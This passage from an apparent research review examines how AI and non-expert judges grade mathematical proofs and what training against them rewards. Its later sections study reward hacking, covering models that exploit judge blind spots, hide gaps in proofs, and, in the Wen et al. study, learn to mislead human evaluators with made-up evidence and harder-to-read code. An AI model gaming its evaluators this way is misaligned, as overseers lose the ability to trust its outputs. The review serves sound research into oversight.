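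This is good evidence for ProofGrader, but it doesn't show that scoring is generally better than comparing. A marking scheme sets how many points each step earns, so it suits a judge that gives points. The experts also worked from the same marking schemes as ProofGrader, and when Ma and colleagues substituted different schemes, ProofGrader agreed less with the experts.

Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, ran a similar test with two open models as judges. They used the same 29 problems and another 60 with eight proofs each. Whether scoring or all-pairs tournaments worked better depended on the judge and the set of problems. On the 29-problem set, a difference of 3.4 points amounts to a single problem.

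Mahdavi and colleagues also found no consistent advantage for the 7-point scale over yes-or-no verdicts. One likely reason is that they averaged 32 verdicts per proof, which recovers some of the detail that a finer scale provides. A proof that gets 25 approvals out of 32 ranks above one that gets 12, whereas a single verdict on each might have left them tied.

One suggestion for handling many candidates is to combine a knockout with repeated verdicts. To choose among 256 proofs, a knockout first cuts the field to 16, and the judge then gives each remaining proof 32 verdicts. This takes 752 calls to the judge, compared with 8,192 for giving every proof 32 verdicts. In a preliminary test on one hard problem from the US olympiad, the combined method picked a correct proof half the time, while a simpler comparison method never did.

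### What the judge is given

A reference solution or marking scheme supplies some of the expertise that a non-expert judge lacks. Ma and colleagues measured its value by giving several judges different materials for the same 435 proofs. This table shows the average difference between the judge's score and the experts', in points on the 0–7 scale:

| Judge | No materials | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
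|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a reference solution or marking scheme, the judges were too generous, and GPT-4o's scores were 2.6 points too high on average. The reference solution alone barely reduced DeepSeek-R1's error, but the marking scheme more than halved it. With a marking scheme, R1's scores were closer to the experts' than o3's were with neither, although o3 is the stronger judge. The scheme states which steps count as progress, so the judge doesn't have to work that out from the solution.

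Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes from existing human solutions, and experts considered about 85% of the schemes reasonable. This method can't be used for unsolved problems, because there is no solution to base a scheme on.

In contrast, Mahdavi and colleagues found that a reference solution and marking scheme did not help either of their two judges pick the best proof, and one judge did worse with them. The findings are compatible, because a marking scheme can improve scoring overall without changing which proof comes top. But they leave it unclear how much such materials help judges compare proofs.

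*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) tested judges on 200 proofs from IMO-GradingBench and counted a proof as passing if experts scored it 6 or 7. Every judge received a reference solution but no problem-specific marking scheme.

| Judge | Agreement with experts on pass or fail | Cost of 200 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.32 |
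| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $32.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (default setting) | 84.0% | $7.07 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.71 |
| Failing every proof | 71.5% | $0 |

The best cheap judges did about as well as the expensive ones. The sample is too small to rank the leaders, and their order changed. DeepSeek-V4-Flash overtook GPT-OSS-120B on the full set of 1,000 proofs, and Gemma-4-31B went from worst to best of the cheap judges on Ma and colleagues' 435 proofs.

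Grayzel also combined the three cheap judges' verdicts. On the full set, a majority vote accepted 91% of the correct proofs and about 16% of the flawed ones. Requiring all three to agree cut these figures to 78% and 7%. Of the 45 flawed proofs that all three accepted, 32 were near misses that experts had scored 4 or 5. The judges could not give those scores because their instructions allowed only 0, 1, 6 and 7.

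Naik and colleagues found a gap of about 10% between small and large judges, while Grayzel found none between the best cheap judges and the expensive ones. Grayzel attributes this to the reference solution, which leaves the judge less to work out. That is plausible, but longer reasoning may also have closed part of the gap. Grayzel ran GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning setting, which in an earlier sample had raised its agreement from 72% at minimal effort to 84%. Grayzel does not claim that the result carries over to judging without a reference solution.

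### High accuracy from surface features

A judge can agree with experts fairly often without following the mathematics. Mahdavi and colleagues showed this on proofs from the Open Proof Corpus, where human graders are about 90% accurate. They wrote a rule that rejects any proof about a triangle and accepts any other proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row. The rule was right 65% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4.1. A small classifier given only a numerical summary of each problem and proof was right 75% of the time, compared with 71% for Claude Sonnet 4.

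The rule works because AI models often get geometry wrong, and because OpenAI's reasoning models, which wrote more of the correct proofs, often separate sections with hyphens. It would stop working if a weaker model used the same layout. A high score on a test like this may therefore be weak evidence of how well the judge will assess proofs by a new author.

To get around this, Mahdavi and colleagues built a second test from problems with numerical answers. For each problem, they collected equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers from the same models. A judge couldn't use the topic or the author's style to tell which answers were right, so if it relied only on these cues, 50% of the solutions it accepted would have the right answer.

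Mahdavi and colleagues then trained a Qwen3 model on expert-graded proofs to make it a better judge. On recent contest proofs, the share of its accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. On the problems with numerical answers, the trained judge was much stricter, accepting only 17% of the solutions with right answers instead of 67%. But the share of its accepted solutions that had right answers only went from 60% to 63%, a change within the margin of error. The team suspects that the model had learned to spot the style of bad proofs, such as missing justifications, without getting better at checking the mathematics.

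### University-level proofs

Judges did much worse on more advanced material. For *QEDBench*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) collected 272 problems from late undergraduate and early graduate courses and had five AI models attempt them. Forty-eight experts graded the proofs. Seven AI judges then graded the same proofs using marking criteria that the experts had refined, so these judges had help too. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9 out of 1, which allows small gaps in the explanation.

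The table shows results for three of the judges. For GPT-5.2 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, the share of correct proofs accepted is calculated from their overall pass rates. The last column assumes, as the previous section did for undergraduates, that a judge that accepts both proofs or neither picks between them at random.

| Judge | Flawed proofs accepted | Correct proofs accepted | Predicted correct choices |
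|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 38.0% | about 91% | 77% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 39.6% | 87.7% | 74% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 74.8% | about 98% | 61% |

A judge might do better than these predictions in a real comparison, because it may see that one proof is stronger even if it would accept both. But the predictions show that a high acceptance rate for correct proofs is of little use if the judge also accepts most flawed ones.

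GPT-5.2 Pro's rate of 38% is much higher than the 5% of flawed olympiad proofs that a closely related model accepted. The criteria and instructions differed, but the errors may also have been harder to find. Gonzalez and colleagues describe many proofs that are well organised and plausible but contain a subtle, fatal gap, such as confusing two ways a sequence of functions can approach a limit. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, while GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

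The judges scored proofs too high in some subjects and too low in others. In combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average. In complex analysis, where experts readily accept standard steps without explanation, DeepSeek-V3's scores were 0.14 too low on average. A developer therefore can't correct a judge's scores by subtracting the same amount from each one.

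### Whether a judge must be able to solve the problem

A model that can judge only the problems it can solve will be of little use for supervising a stronger one. Gonzalez and colleagues cite *No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) as evidence that AI judges fail on problems they can't solve themselves.

The paper's results by subject are weak evidence that solving ability affects judging. Some judges inflated scores most in combinatorics, where the proof-writing models also struggled. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed every differential equations problem but only 27% of the combinatorics problems. However, a lenient judge has more chances to inflate scores in a subject with more flawed proofs. If a judge overrates every flawed proof by 0.5 and scores correct ones accurately, its average inflation is 0.05 where 10% of proofs are flawed and 0.35 where 70% are, even though it is no worse at judging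 in the harder subject.

Even a judge more capable than the author can fail when the problem is hard and correct proofs are rare. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to check 48 proofs that the much weaker GPT-OSS-120B had written for two of the hardest problems from the 2025 US olympiad. None of the proofs was correct. GPT-5 rejected 85% of them but accepted seven, all of which had critical errors. Neither a reference solution nor a majority vote of five verdicts fixed the problem.

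A weaker model has also judged much stronger ones with some success. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B to filter out incorrect solutions to 382 competition problems with known final answers. It solved 41% of the problems itself, but checked solutions from models as strong as GPT-5.6 Sol, which solved 93%. It compared each final answer with the known one, then checked that each step was justified. The researchers compared its decisions on a sample of 200 solutions with GPT-5.4's and settled the disagreements by hand. By this check, 93.5% of its decisions were correct.

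So a model can usefully screen some work it could not have produced, at least when it is given the answer. But having the answer makes this much easier, because many flawed solutions end with a wrong number. The sample also mixes problems GPT-OSS-120B can solve with ones it can't. A cleaner test would withhold the answers and measure its accuracy separately on the problems it can't solve.

Judges may have particular trouble with proofs from related models. In Ma and colleagues' test, Gemini 2.5 Pro overrated its own proofs by an average of 1.42 points and DeepSeek-R1's by 0.45, and slightly underrated o3's. One possible reason is that a model that makes an error when writing a proof may also miss that error when judging it. But Gonzalez and colleagues found almost no tendency for judges to favour their own model family once they allowed for the quality of the proofs.

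The evidence suggests that skill at solving problems helps a judge but is neither strictly necessary nor sufficient. Reference solutions and marking schemes can make up for some of what a weak judge lacks, so results that rely on them don't show how well the same judge would do on an unsolved problem. A later section covers help from a critic, which a judge can get even when no one has solved the problem.

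### Ranking proofs that are already correct

When Lean or an expert has established that both proofs are correct, the judge only has to decide which is clearer or more useful. In *ProofJudge*, Caldwell (2026) tested this on Mathlib, the largest library of mathematics written in Lean. Volunteers submit proofs to Mathlib, and human reviewers often send them back for improvement even though Lean accepts them. Caldwell collected 218 pairs, each with an early version of a proof and the version that Mathlib finally accepted.

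Six AI judges scored each version separately on five qualities, including clear structure and good use of existing results. They could search the Mathlib library as it stood when the author submitted the proof. In one case, the first version rebuilt a result that Mathlib already contained, and the accepted version replaced this duplication with a single line. All six judges found the duplication every time and marked the first version down for it.

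The best judge, Claude Sonnet 5, gave the accepted version the higher score in 80.8% of pairs. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in 75.2%, two open models in about 70%, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 63.5%. Random guessing would give 50%. Claude Sonnet 5 may have had an advantage, because Caldwell also used it to select pairs with significant differences, and it may have picked out more of the differences it could recognise.

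Rerunning the same judge also reversed between a fifth and nearly half of its verdicts. Since the judge scored the two versions in separate sessions, a small change in either score could reverse a close result. Showing both versions together might help, for the reasons given earlier about shifting standards, but that would need a separate test.

Petrov and colleagues showed GPT-OSS-120B pairs of solutions and asked which needed less heavy calculation and, separately, which was easier to follow. They then used a Bradley-Terry model to rank the AI models that wrote the solutions. They don't treat the results as a ranking from good to bad. A proof with less calculation may be easier to check, but spelling out the calculations leaves less room to skip an important step.

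The rankings made sense only because the researchers had first removed incorrect solutions. Step-3.5-Flash, for example, solved 34% of the problems. When it and GPT-5.6 Sol had both solved a problem correctly, their ratings imply that the judge would find Sol's solution less calculation-heavy 76% of the time. With incorrect solutions included, that figure drops to 35%. Step-3.5-Flash's failed attempts often gave broad, simple arguments that did not work, and the judge rated them highly for being simple. Without the filter, 18 of the 20 ratings for the five most accurate models fell, while 26 of the 32 ratings for the other eight rose.

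Asking for a simpler style can also make proofs worse. When Petrov and colleagues told models to write as briefly as possible, the share of problems they solved correctly fell by a median of 10.9 percentage points, because the models left out difficult steps or stated them without proof. A milder request for brevity lowered the share by 5.5 points.

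## What training on a non-expert's comparisons rewards

Tests of judges use proofs that people or AI models have already written, but training moves the model towards writing whatever the judge rates highly. That includes proofs the judge rates too highly, so a mistake that is rare in the test can become common after training.

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones. If its mistakes are random, a model can get more proofs accepted only by writing more correct ones. But suppose the wrong proofs it accepts are always of one type, such as those that cite an impressive theorem. A model can then get every proof accepted by writing only wrong proofs of that type, while a model that writes ordinary correct proofs gets 90% accepted. An accuracy test would give the same result in both cases.

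Reward hacking is when a model raises its reward by exploiting such mistakes instead of doing the task better. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit. Its judges had a simpler job than checking proofs, because they only compared a final answer with the known one. Fine-tuning a small judge on labelled examples raised the share it recognised of correct answers that a rule-based checker had rejected, from 49% to 62%. A model trained with the original judge reached a best average of 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks. A model trained with the more accurate judge reached a best average of 55.6% and learned to exploit the judge.

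In experiments with small models, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, 2026) found that a judge's accuracy before training did not predict whether a model would exploit the judge, and that models did so only on hard problems. They had deliberately taught most of the models some flawed answers first, so their results do not show how often models would exploit a judge without being taught such answers.

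### What the pairs contain

Judges also compare two incorrect proofs more often when problems are hard. If a share p of a model's proofs are correct, a random pair contains exactly one correct proof with probability 2p(1 − p) and none with probability (1 − p)².

| Proofs that are correct | Pairs with exactly one correct proof | Pairs with none | Pairs with two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
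| 10% | 18% | 81% | 1% |
| 1% | 2% | 98% | 0.01% |

If 1% of proofs are correct, about 198 of every 10,000 comparisons include exactly one correct proof. By the formula used earlier for undergraduates, a judge that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of wrong ones would choose the correct proof in 85% of these pairs, giving 168 votes for the correct proof and 30 for the wrong one. In another 9,801 comparisons, both proofs are wrong and the judge votes for the one that looks better. A reward model fitted to all the votes therefore learns mainly from comparisons between wrong proofs.

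Votes between wrong proofs can still be useful. An expert would tend to prefer the more nearly complete proof, so training on expert votes would move the model toward complete proofs. A non-expert who cannot tell a small gap from a fatal one has to judge by other features, such as whether a proof appears to cover every case. If one proof is explicitly limited to even numbers and another appears to cover all numbers, the non-expert may prefer the second even if its argument for odd numbers is nonsense. Training on such votes would teach the model to hide gaps.

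The table's figures are also optimistic, because they hold only if every problem is equally hard. Suppose a model never solves half of the problems and gets 20% of its proofs right on the other half. It is right 10% of the time overall, but only 16% of pairs for the same problem include exactly one correct proof. If it always solves one problem in ten and never solves the rest, it is also right 10% of the time, but no pair includes exactly one correct proof.

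Accepting or rejecting proofs one at a time has the same problem, as it did for the AI judges in the previous section. If 10% of all proofs are correct, about 33% of the proofs this judge accepts are correct, but if only 1% are, that share falls to about 4%.

Some training methods then give extra weight to the rare acceptances. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which several projects use to train models on mathematics, takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the average for all attempts at the same problem, and divides by the standard deviation. If the judge accepts one attempt out of eight, that attempt scores 2.5. If it accepts six out of eight, each accepted attempt scores 0.54. A wrong proof that is the only one accepted on a hard problem therefore has over four times the influence of an accepted proof on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues say this is why exploitation was confined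 to hard problems.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

So far this sounds hopeless, but a biased judge can still improve a model's work. The simplest way to use a judge is to generate n attempts and keep the one with the highest score, a method known as best-of-n. Take the earlier model of a judge swayed by surface features, without the noise:

judged score = quality + w × appeal

Suppose quality and appeal are independent across attempts, and each follows a standard normal distribution. Let E(n) be the expected maximum of n draws from that distribution, so E(16) is about 1.77.

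1. The judged score has variance 1 + w², so the highest of n scores is on average E(n) × √(1 + w²).
2. Quality contributes 1 part in 1 + w² of the variance, so an attempt with score s has an expected quality of s/(1 + w²).
3. The chosen attempt's expected quality is therefore E(n)/√(1 + w²), and its expected appeal is w times as much.

If w is 2, the judge cares twice as much about appeal as about quality and picks the better of two random attempts 65% of the time. These are the results, in standard deviations above the average attempt:

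| Attempts | Quality if the judge saw only quality | Quality of the judge's choice | Appeal of the judge's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 1.58 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.12 | 2.24 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.45 | 2.90 |

Quality keeps rising, though more slowly than appeal. In this model, no value of w makes selection harmful, but a judge's strong surface bias makes it inefficient.

### Where selection stops helping

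The result depends on assumptions that proofs can easily violate, such as that quality has no upper limit. A correct proof cannot become more correct, so once all of a model's attempts are correct, further selection only makes the chosen proof more appealing. Quality is also limited when the model cannot solve the problem. All of its attempts are then wrong, and if they also differ little in partial progress, the best of 1,000 will only be more convincing than the best of 16.

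Another assumption is that quality and appeal are equally easy to raise. Best-of-n only picks from what the model already writes, whereas training can change it. Suppose training raises quality by q and appeal by a, at a cost of cq² + a², so that quality costs c times as much as appeal. With a total budget K, the way to raise the judged score most gives

q = √K / √(c + c²w²) and a = c × w × q

When c is 1, quality rises by √K/√(1 + w²), which has the same form as best-of-n. When c is 10 and w is 2, quality rises about a ninth as much, and appeal rises 20 times as much as quality. Quality still rises, but only because raising appeal doesn't lower it. If each point of appeal lowered quality by even 0.06 points, training would make the proofs worse. Leaving out a difficult step could easily have this effect, because it makes a proof smoother but less complete.

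The third assumption is that very high appeal is extremely rare, as it is under a normal distribution. A proof with an outstanding score then usually has some quality as well. This changes if a few proofs have enormous appeal because they contain something the judge badly overrates. Suppose 10% of proofs are correct, and a proof's judged score is its appeal, plus 1 point if it is correct. In the last column below, the share of proofs with appeal greater than x is 1/x², for any x of at least 1.

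| Proofs with a judged score above | Share correct if appeal is normal | Share correct if extreme appeal is more common |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 31% |
| 3 | 65% | 20% |
| 4 | 83% | 16% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 12% |

For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 proofs are correct. A correct proof scores above 3 if its appeal is above 2, which is true of a quarter of the correct proofs, or 25. A wrong proof scores above 3 only if its appeal is above 3, which is true of a ninth of the wrong proofs, or 100. So 20% of the proofs scoring above 3 are correct. As the threshold rises, the extra point for correctness matters less, and this share falls back towards 10%.

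Which column fits a real judge depends on its worst mistakes, and a test made of ordinary proofs may not contain any of them.

### Reward models pushed too far

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao and colleagues (2022) used a "gold" reward model in place of a human judge. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, to predict the gold model's preferences, and then optimised a language model against the proxy. The language model's score from the gold model rose at first and later fell.

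As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose and then fell. The standard measure of this movement is KL divergence, which is zero if the model's outputs are distributed exactly as before. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) summarises the finding that, for a divergence K, the gold score initially grows like √K and decreases beyond some point.

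The simple model above predicts the initial growth. Shifting a normal distribution by d standard deviations produces a divergence of K = d²/2, so the shift and the gain in quality both grow like √K. But quality never falls in that model, so at least one of its assumptions must have failed in the experiments.

If d is √K, the gold score follows this curve:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and how much data it was trained on. The score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at d = e^(α/β). Training about 2.7 times as far as the best distance, or 7.4 times as far measured in K, therefore erases the entire gain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train directly on comparisons without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's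 preferences to measure quality. Correcting for length during training did not remove the fall in quality and may have made it worse.

The gold model was right by definition in these experiments, so they measure only how much the reward model differs from the judge it imitates. More comparisons can reduce that difference, but they cannot correct a non-expert's mistakes, which the reward model will also learn.

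Gao and colleagues also found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. Such a penalty did help in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), where a model learned to solve school mathematics problems with a small AI model as its judge. Without a penalty, the judge's scores rose sharply while the model's accuracy on test problems peaked early, even though the judge was given the right answer. The penalty mostly prevented this. Both results make sense if the penalty works by keeping the model from moving too far, without making the judge any better. Penalising large gradients, which training uses to update the model, worked better still. With this method, a weaker judge gave results as good as those from a stronger judge without it.

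### People judging a model before and after training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test with human judges. People assessed a model's work on two tasks with known right answers, before and after the model was trained.

In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. The students could run the program on their own tests.

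Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model with either a task-specific reward model, which had learned from people's assessments of such arguments, or a general one, which had learned from users' comparisons of chatbots. They found that people usually write a few simple tests for programs, so on programming problems they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

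| Task and reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues measured false acceptance on items that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of items does not explain the increase in false acceptance. Reduced effort by the judges does not explain it either, since they used their full three minutes on the questions both times and spent slightly more time on the programs after training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for being right, correctness improved and false acceptance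 rose much less.

After training, the model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Its programs became harder to read, so the students judging them relied more on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed. One program passed every test its judge had written but 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the judge's first test.

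### How much of the result survives

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and argued that the training was unrealistic. On the question-answering task, the code cut each passage off after a few hundred tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question, so the model could rarely work out the right answer. The reward models were not given the passage at all, so they could not assess whether the model's answer was correct.

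Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three cases, questions with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original experiment. When they kept Llama 3.1 and its reasoning but again cut the passage short and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it did not fall as the reward rose. Access to the passage therefore explains most of the improvement, but Llama 3.1 or its reasoning also made a difference.

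They did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two cases. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length. This might have encouraged dense code, but they were less sure how much this mattered.

A version of the critique on LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original team. The team says that many developers shorten inputs this way, and that it withheld the passage on purpose because people with little time cannot check long documents. A table in the paper's appendix lists the reward models' inputs without the passage, but the paper presents its training as standard, and few readers would have guessed that most questions were unanswerable.

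The criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models misleading, but people still accepted more wrong answers from these particular models. The flaw is also informative about non-expert judges, because a reward model without access to the passage can reward an argument only for sounding right, much like a reader who cannot follow a proof. Training on its scores produced more convincing wrong answers, while training with a reward model that was given the passage produced more correct answers.

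### Provers trained against AI judges

Two projects have used an AI judge's scores to train models to write proofs, and then checked the results in another way. Both projects went fairly well, but both judges had expert help.

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score AI-written proofs as 1, 0.5 or 0, then trained a judge to list a proof's errors and predict its score. The judge could earn full reward for predicting the right score even if the errors it listed weren't real, so they trained another model to check them. They then used the judge's scores to train the prover, the model that writes the proofs. About a quarter of the prover's reward depended on assessing its own proof accurately, so it earned more by reporting a mistake it could not fix.

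As the prover improved, Shao and colleagues retrained the judge on the new proofs. This addresses the main weakness of a fixed judge, which is that it doesn't adapt as the prover's writing changes. In the last two rounds, they replaced human labels with automatic ones, labeling a proof correct if many checks found no confirmed error. A flawed proof would therefore be labeled correct in the judge's training data if every check missed the error. They report that the automatic labels matched expert opinion well in spot checks.

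Experts graded the competition results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which the best human score was 90. So, at least on competition problems, the prover had not just learned to write flawed proofs that its judge would accept. But the judge was not a non-expert. It was closely matched with the prover, because Shao and colleagues started the prover from the trained judge.

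*QED-Nano* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) used a less capable judge, GPT-OSS-20B, to train a much smaller prover. On two sets of olympiad-style proof problems, the judge itself scored 38.3% and 38.4%. With Gemini 3 Pro as the grader, the prover's score rose during this stage of training from 39.5% to 40.0% on the first set and from 33.3% to 44.9% on the second. On problems with known final answers, its score rose from 57.5% to 67.5%. This gain is more reassuring, because a persuasive style does not help when a program or person only compares answers.

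An experienced member of the team also read a sample of the proofs and found no clear reward hacking. The reader disagreed strongly with Gemini 3 Pro on only one problem, where the prover wrote a long calculation with an algebraic mistake and too many gaps. Errors are easy to miss in a long calculation, but Qu and colleagues point out that other models often tried similar approaches.

The judge in this project had a detailed marking scheme, written by Gemini 3 Pro, for every problem. Qu and colleagues also removed problems that no attempt had solved, so the prover did not train on problems where every comparison would have been between wrong proofs. A developer can do the same with contest problems, but in research, the problems that no attempt has solved may be the ones that matter most. A later section covers cases in which a model learns to outperform its judge.

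### A judge who sees only part of what matters

The cases in which training goes wrong have a common structure. The judge rates what they believe the model did, and training raises that rating. If the belief is wrong, then

believed quality = true quality + overestimate − underestimate

Training on a non-expert's comparisons can raise the judge's opinion of a model's work by improving the work, by making the judge overestimate it more, or by making the judge underestimate it less. The second misleads the judge, while the third is harmless in itself but may waste effort, for instance when a model adds two pages of routine algebra to reassure a judge who distrusts a short correct proof.

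An old example of overestimation is a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall that the judges saw only a video, and sometimes rewarded the hand when it was in front of the ball because they believed it was holding it.

A judge can be misled even if their beliefs start out accurate. Suppose a non-expert can check a written-out step but not a citation of an unfamiliar lemma. Citations in the proofs they have seen are right 80% of the time, so they give each new one an 80% chance of being right. A model whose written-out steps are right 60% of the time will get better ratings by citing lemmas instead, even if only 30% of those citations are right. The judge's 80% was a fair estimate until training rewarded the model for citing more.

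In 2024, Lang and colleagues studied this problem by describing a judge's belief as a probability distribution over everything that might have happened. They showed in small examples that knowing these beliefs can help a developer learn from faulty feedback. Lang and Forré think people can't realistically hold such detailed beliefs. They assume instead that people think in terms of features, such as whether a proof is correct or clear, and add up the values of the features they believe are present.

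For instance, suppose a judge gives the polished argument about divisibility by 3 a score of 10, believing it to be fully correct and fully clear. The same judge gives the clumsy proof a 4, believing it to be half correct and not clear at all. If C is the value of correctness and L the value of clarity, then

C + L = 10 and ½C = 4

So C is 8 and L is 2. But the polished argument, though clear, is incorrect, and the clumsy one is correct. By the judge's own values, the polished argument deserves a 2 and the clumsy proof an 8, which reverses the order.

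This works only if the judge's beliefs about different outputs vary enough to separate the features. Suppose another judge assumes that every clear proof is correct and every unclear one is incorrect. They give the polished argument a 10 and the clumsy proof a 0. From these scores we can tell only that C + L is 10. C could be 8 or 2, and more scores of the same kind won't tell us which. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity remains. Judges who rely heavily on surface features are the most likely to leave this ambiguity.

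The method also requires the developer to know which features the judge cares about, what the judge believes about each output, and which features each output actually has. For proofs, the last requirement is the hardest. The calculation above reversed the order only because we knew that the polished argument was incorrect, and a developer who knew which proofs were correct would not need the judge. The method is more useful when the developer is unsure what people value, but with proofs, developers already know they want correct ones.

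Lang and Forré accept that nobody can specify a person's beliefs exactly. They prove that a less exact model is enough if it is complete and can represent every set of values and feedback that the exact one could. They suggest that adapting a large AI model whose internal features can be translated into human ones might produce such a model, but they have not tested this.

For proofs, it would work only if the AI model internally represents whether an argument is correct and developers can find that representation. Wen and colleagues tried something similar with their programming model. They used a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect incorrect programs. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained to pass the two easiest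 tests.

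## When a model learns more than its judge knows

Training on a flawed judge's choices can also produce a model that is better than the judge. The QED-Nano prover from the previous section outperformed its judge on one set of problems, although that judge had marking schemes, which a non-expert would not have. Researchers have also reported gains from weak supervision without such help. They have several explanations, each of which fails under a different kind of judging error. Random errors may average out, comparing two poor outputs may still show which direction is better, or a capable model may already represent the property that the judge's labels describe badly.

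### Errors that average out

Pooling votes on one pair of proofs cancels random errors, and training a reward model does something similar across different pairs. Suppose a judge sees 10,000 pairs in which one proof covers every case and the other leaves a case out. The judge picks the complete proof only 60% of the time, because of lapses of attention unrelated to the proofs. A reward model fitted to these choices scores complete proofs higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. That small difference is enough for the reward model to rank every pair correctly, even though the judge gets 40% of them wrong.

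This works because nothing in the proofs predicts the lapses. Now suppose the judge picks the complete proof 90% of the time when it is the more fluent one and 30% of the time when it is the less fluent one. If each case makes up half the pairs, the judge is again right 60% of the time. But a reward model that can detect fluency will learn to prefer the fluent proof even when it is incomplete. It then ranks only half the pairs correctly, which is worse than the judge.

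### Two poor outputs and the difference between them

When both proofs in a pair are poor, imitating either one would make a good model worse. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that the model can still improve by learning from the difference between the two. They mostly used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons by making the chosen output more likely relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

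Geng and colleagues showed this effect in a toy experiment with a small Llama model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response. When they trained it to imitate responses with three headings, the average fell to 4.4. When they instead trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two, the average rose to 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. Training it to prefer two headings to three cut the average to 1.1. Training it on pairs in which both responses had three headings left the average almost unchanged from 5.9.

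The model went far beyond anything in its training data, and further than any reader would want. A comparison shows which direction is better, but not where to stop. If a judge tends to choose proofs that cite impressive theorems, the same training could lead the model to keep adding citations.

The main experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on example responses but not yet on comparisons. The standard next stage of training uses GPT-4o to score responses from much stronger models, which costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead used responses from two small models in the same family. For each prompt, they labelled the larger model's response as chosen and the smaller model's as rejected, without comparing the two.

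The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks and scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Before this training, Tülu averaged 57.2 on the 11 benchmarks and scored 76.0 on GSM8K.

| Training pairs | Preferred model's own average | Tülu's average afterwards | Preferred model's own GSM8K score | Tülu's GSM8K score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B over Qwen 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.2 | 79.8 |
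| Llama 3B over Llama 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 | 75.7 | 81.5 |
| Qwen 3B over Qwen 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 | 77.7 | 83.4 |
| Standard recipe with GPT-4o | – | 63.0 | – | 84.2 |

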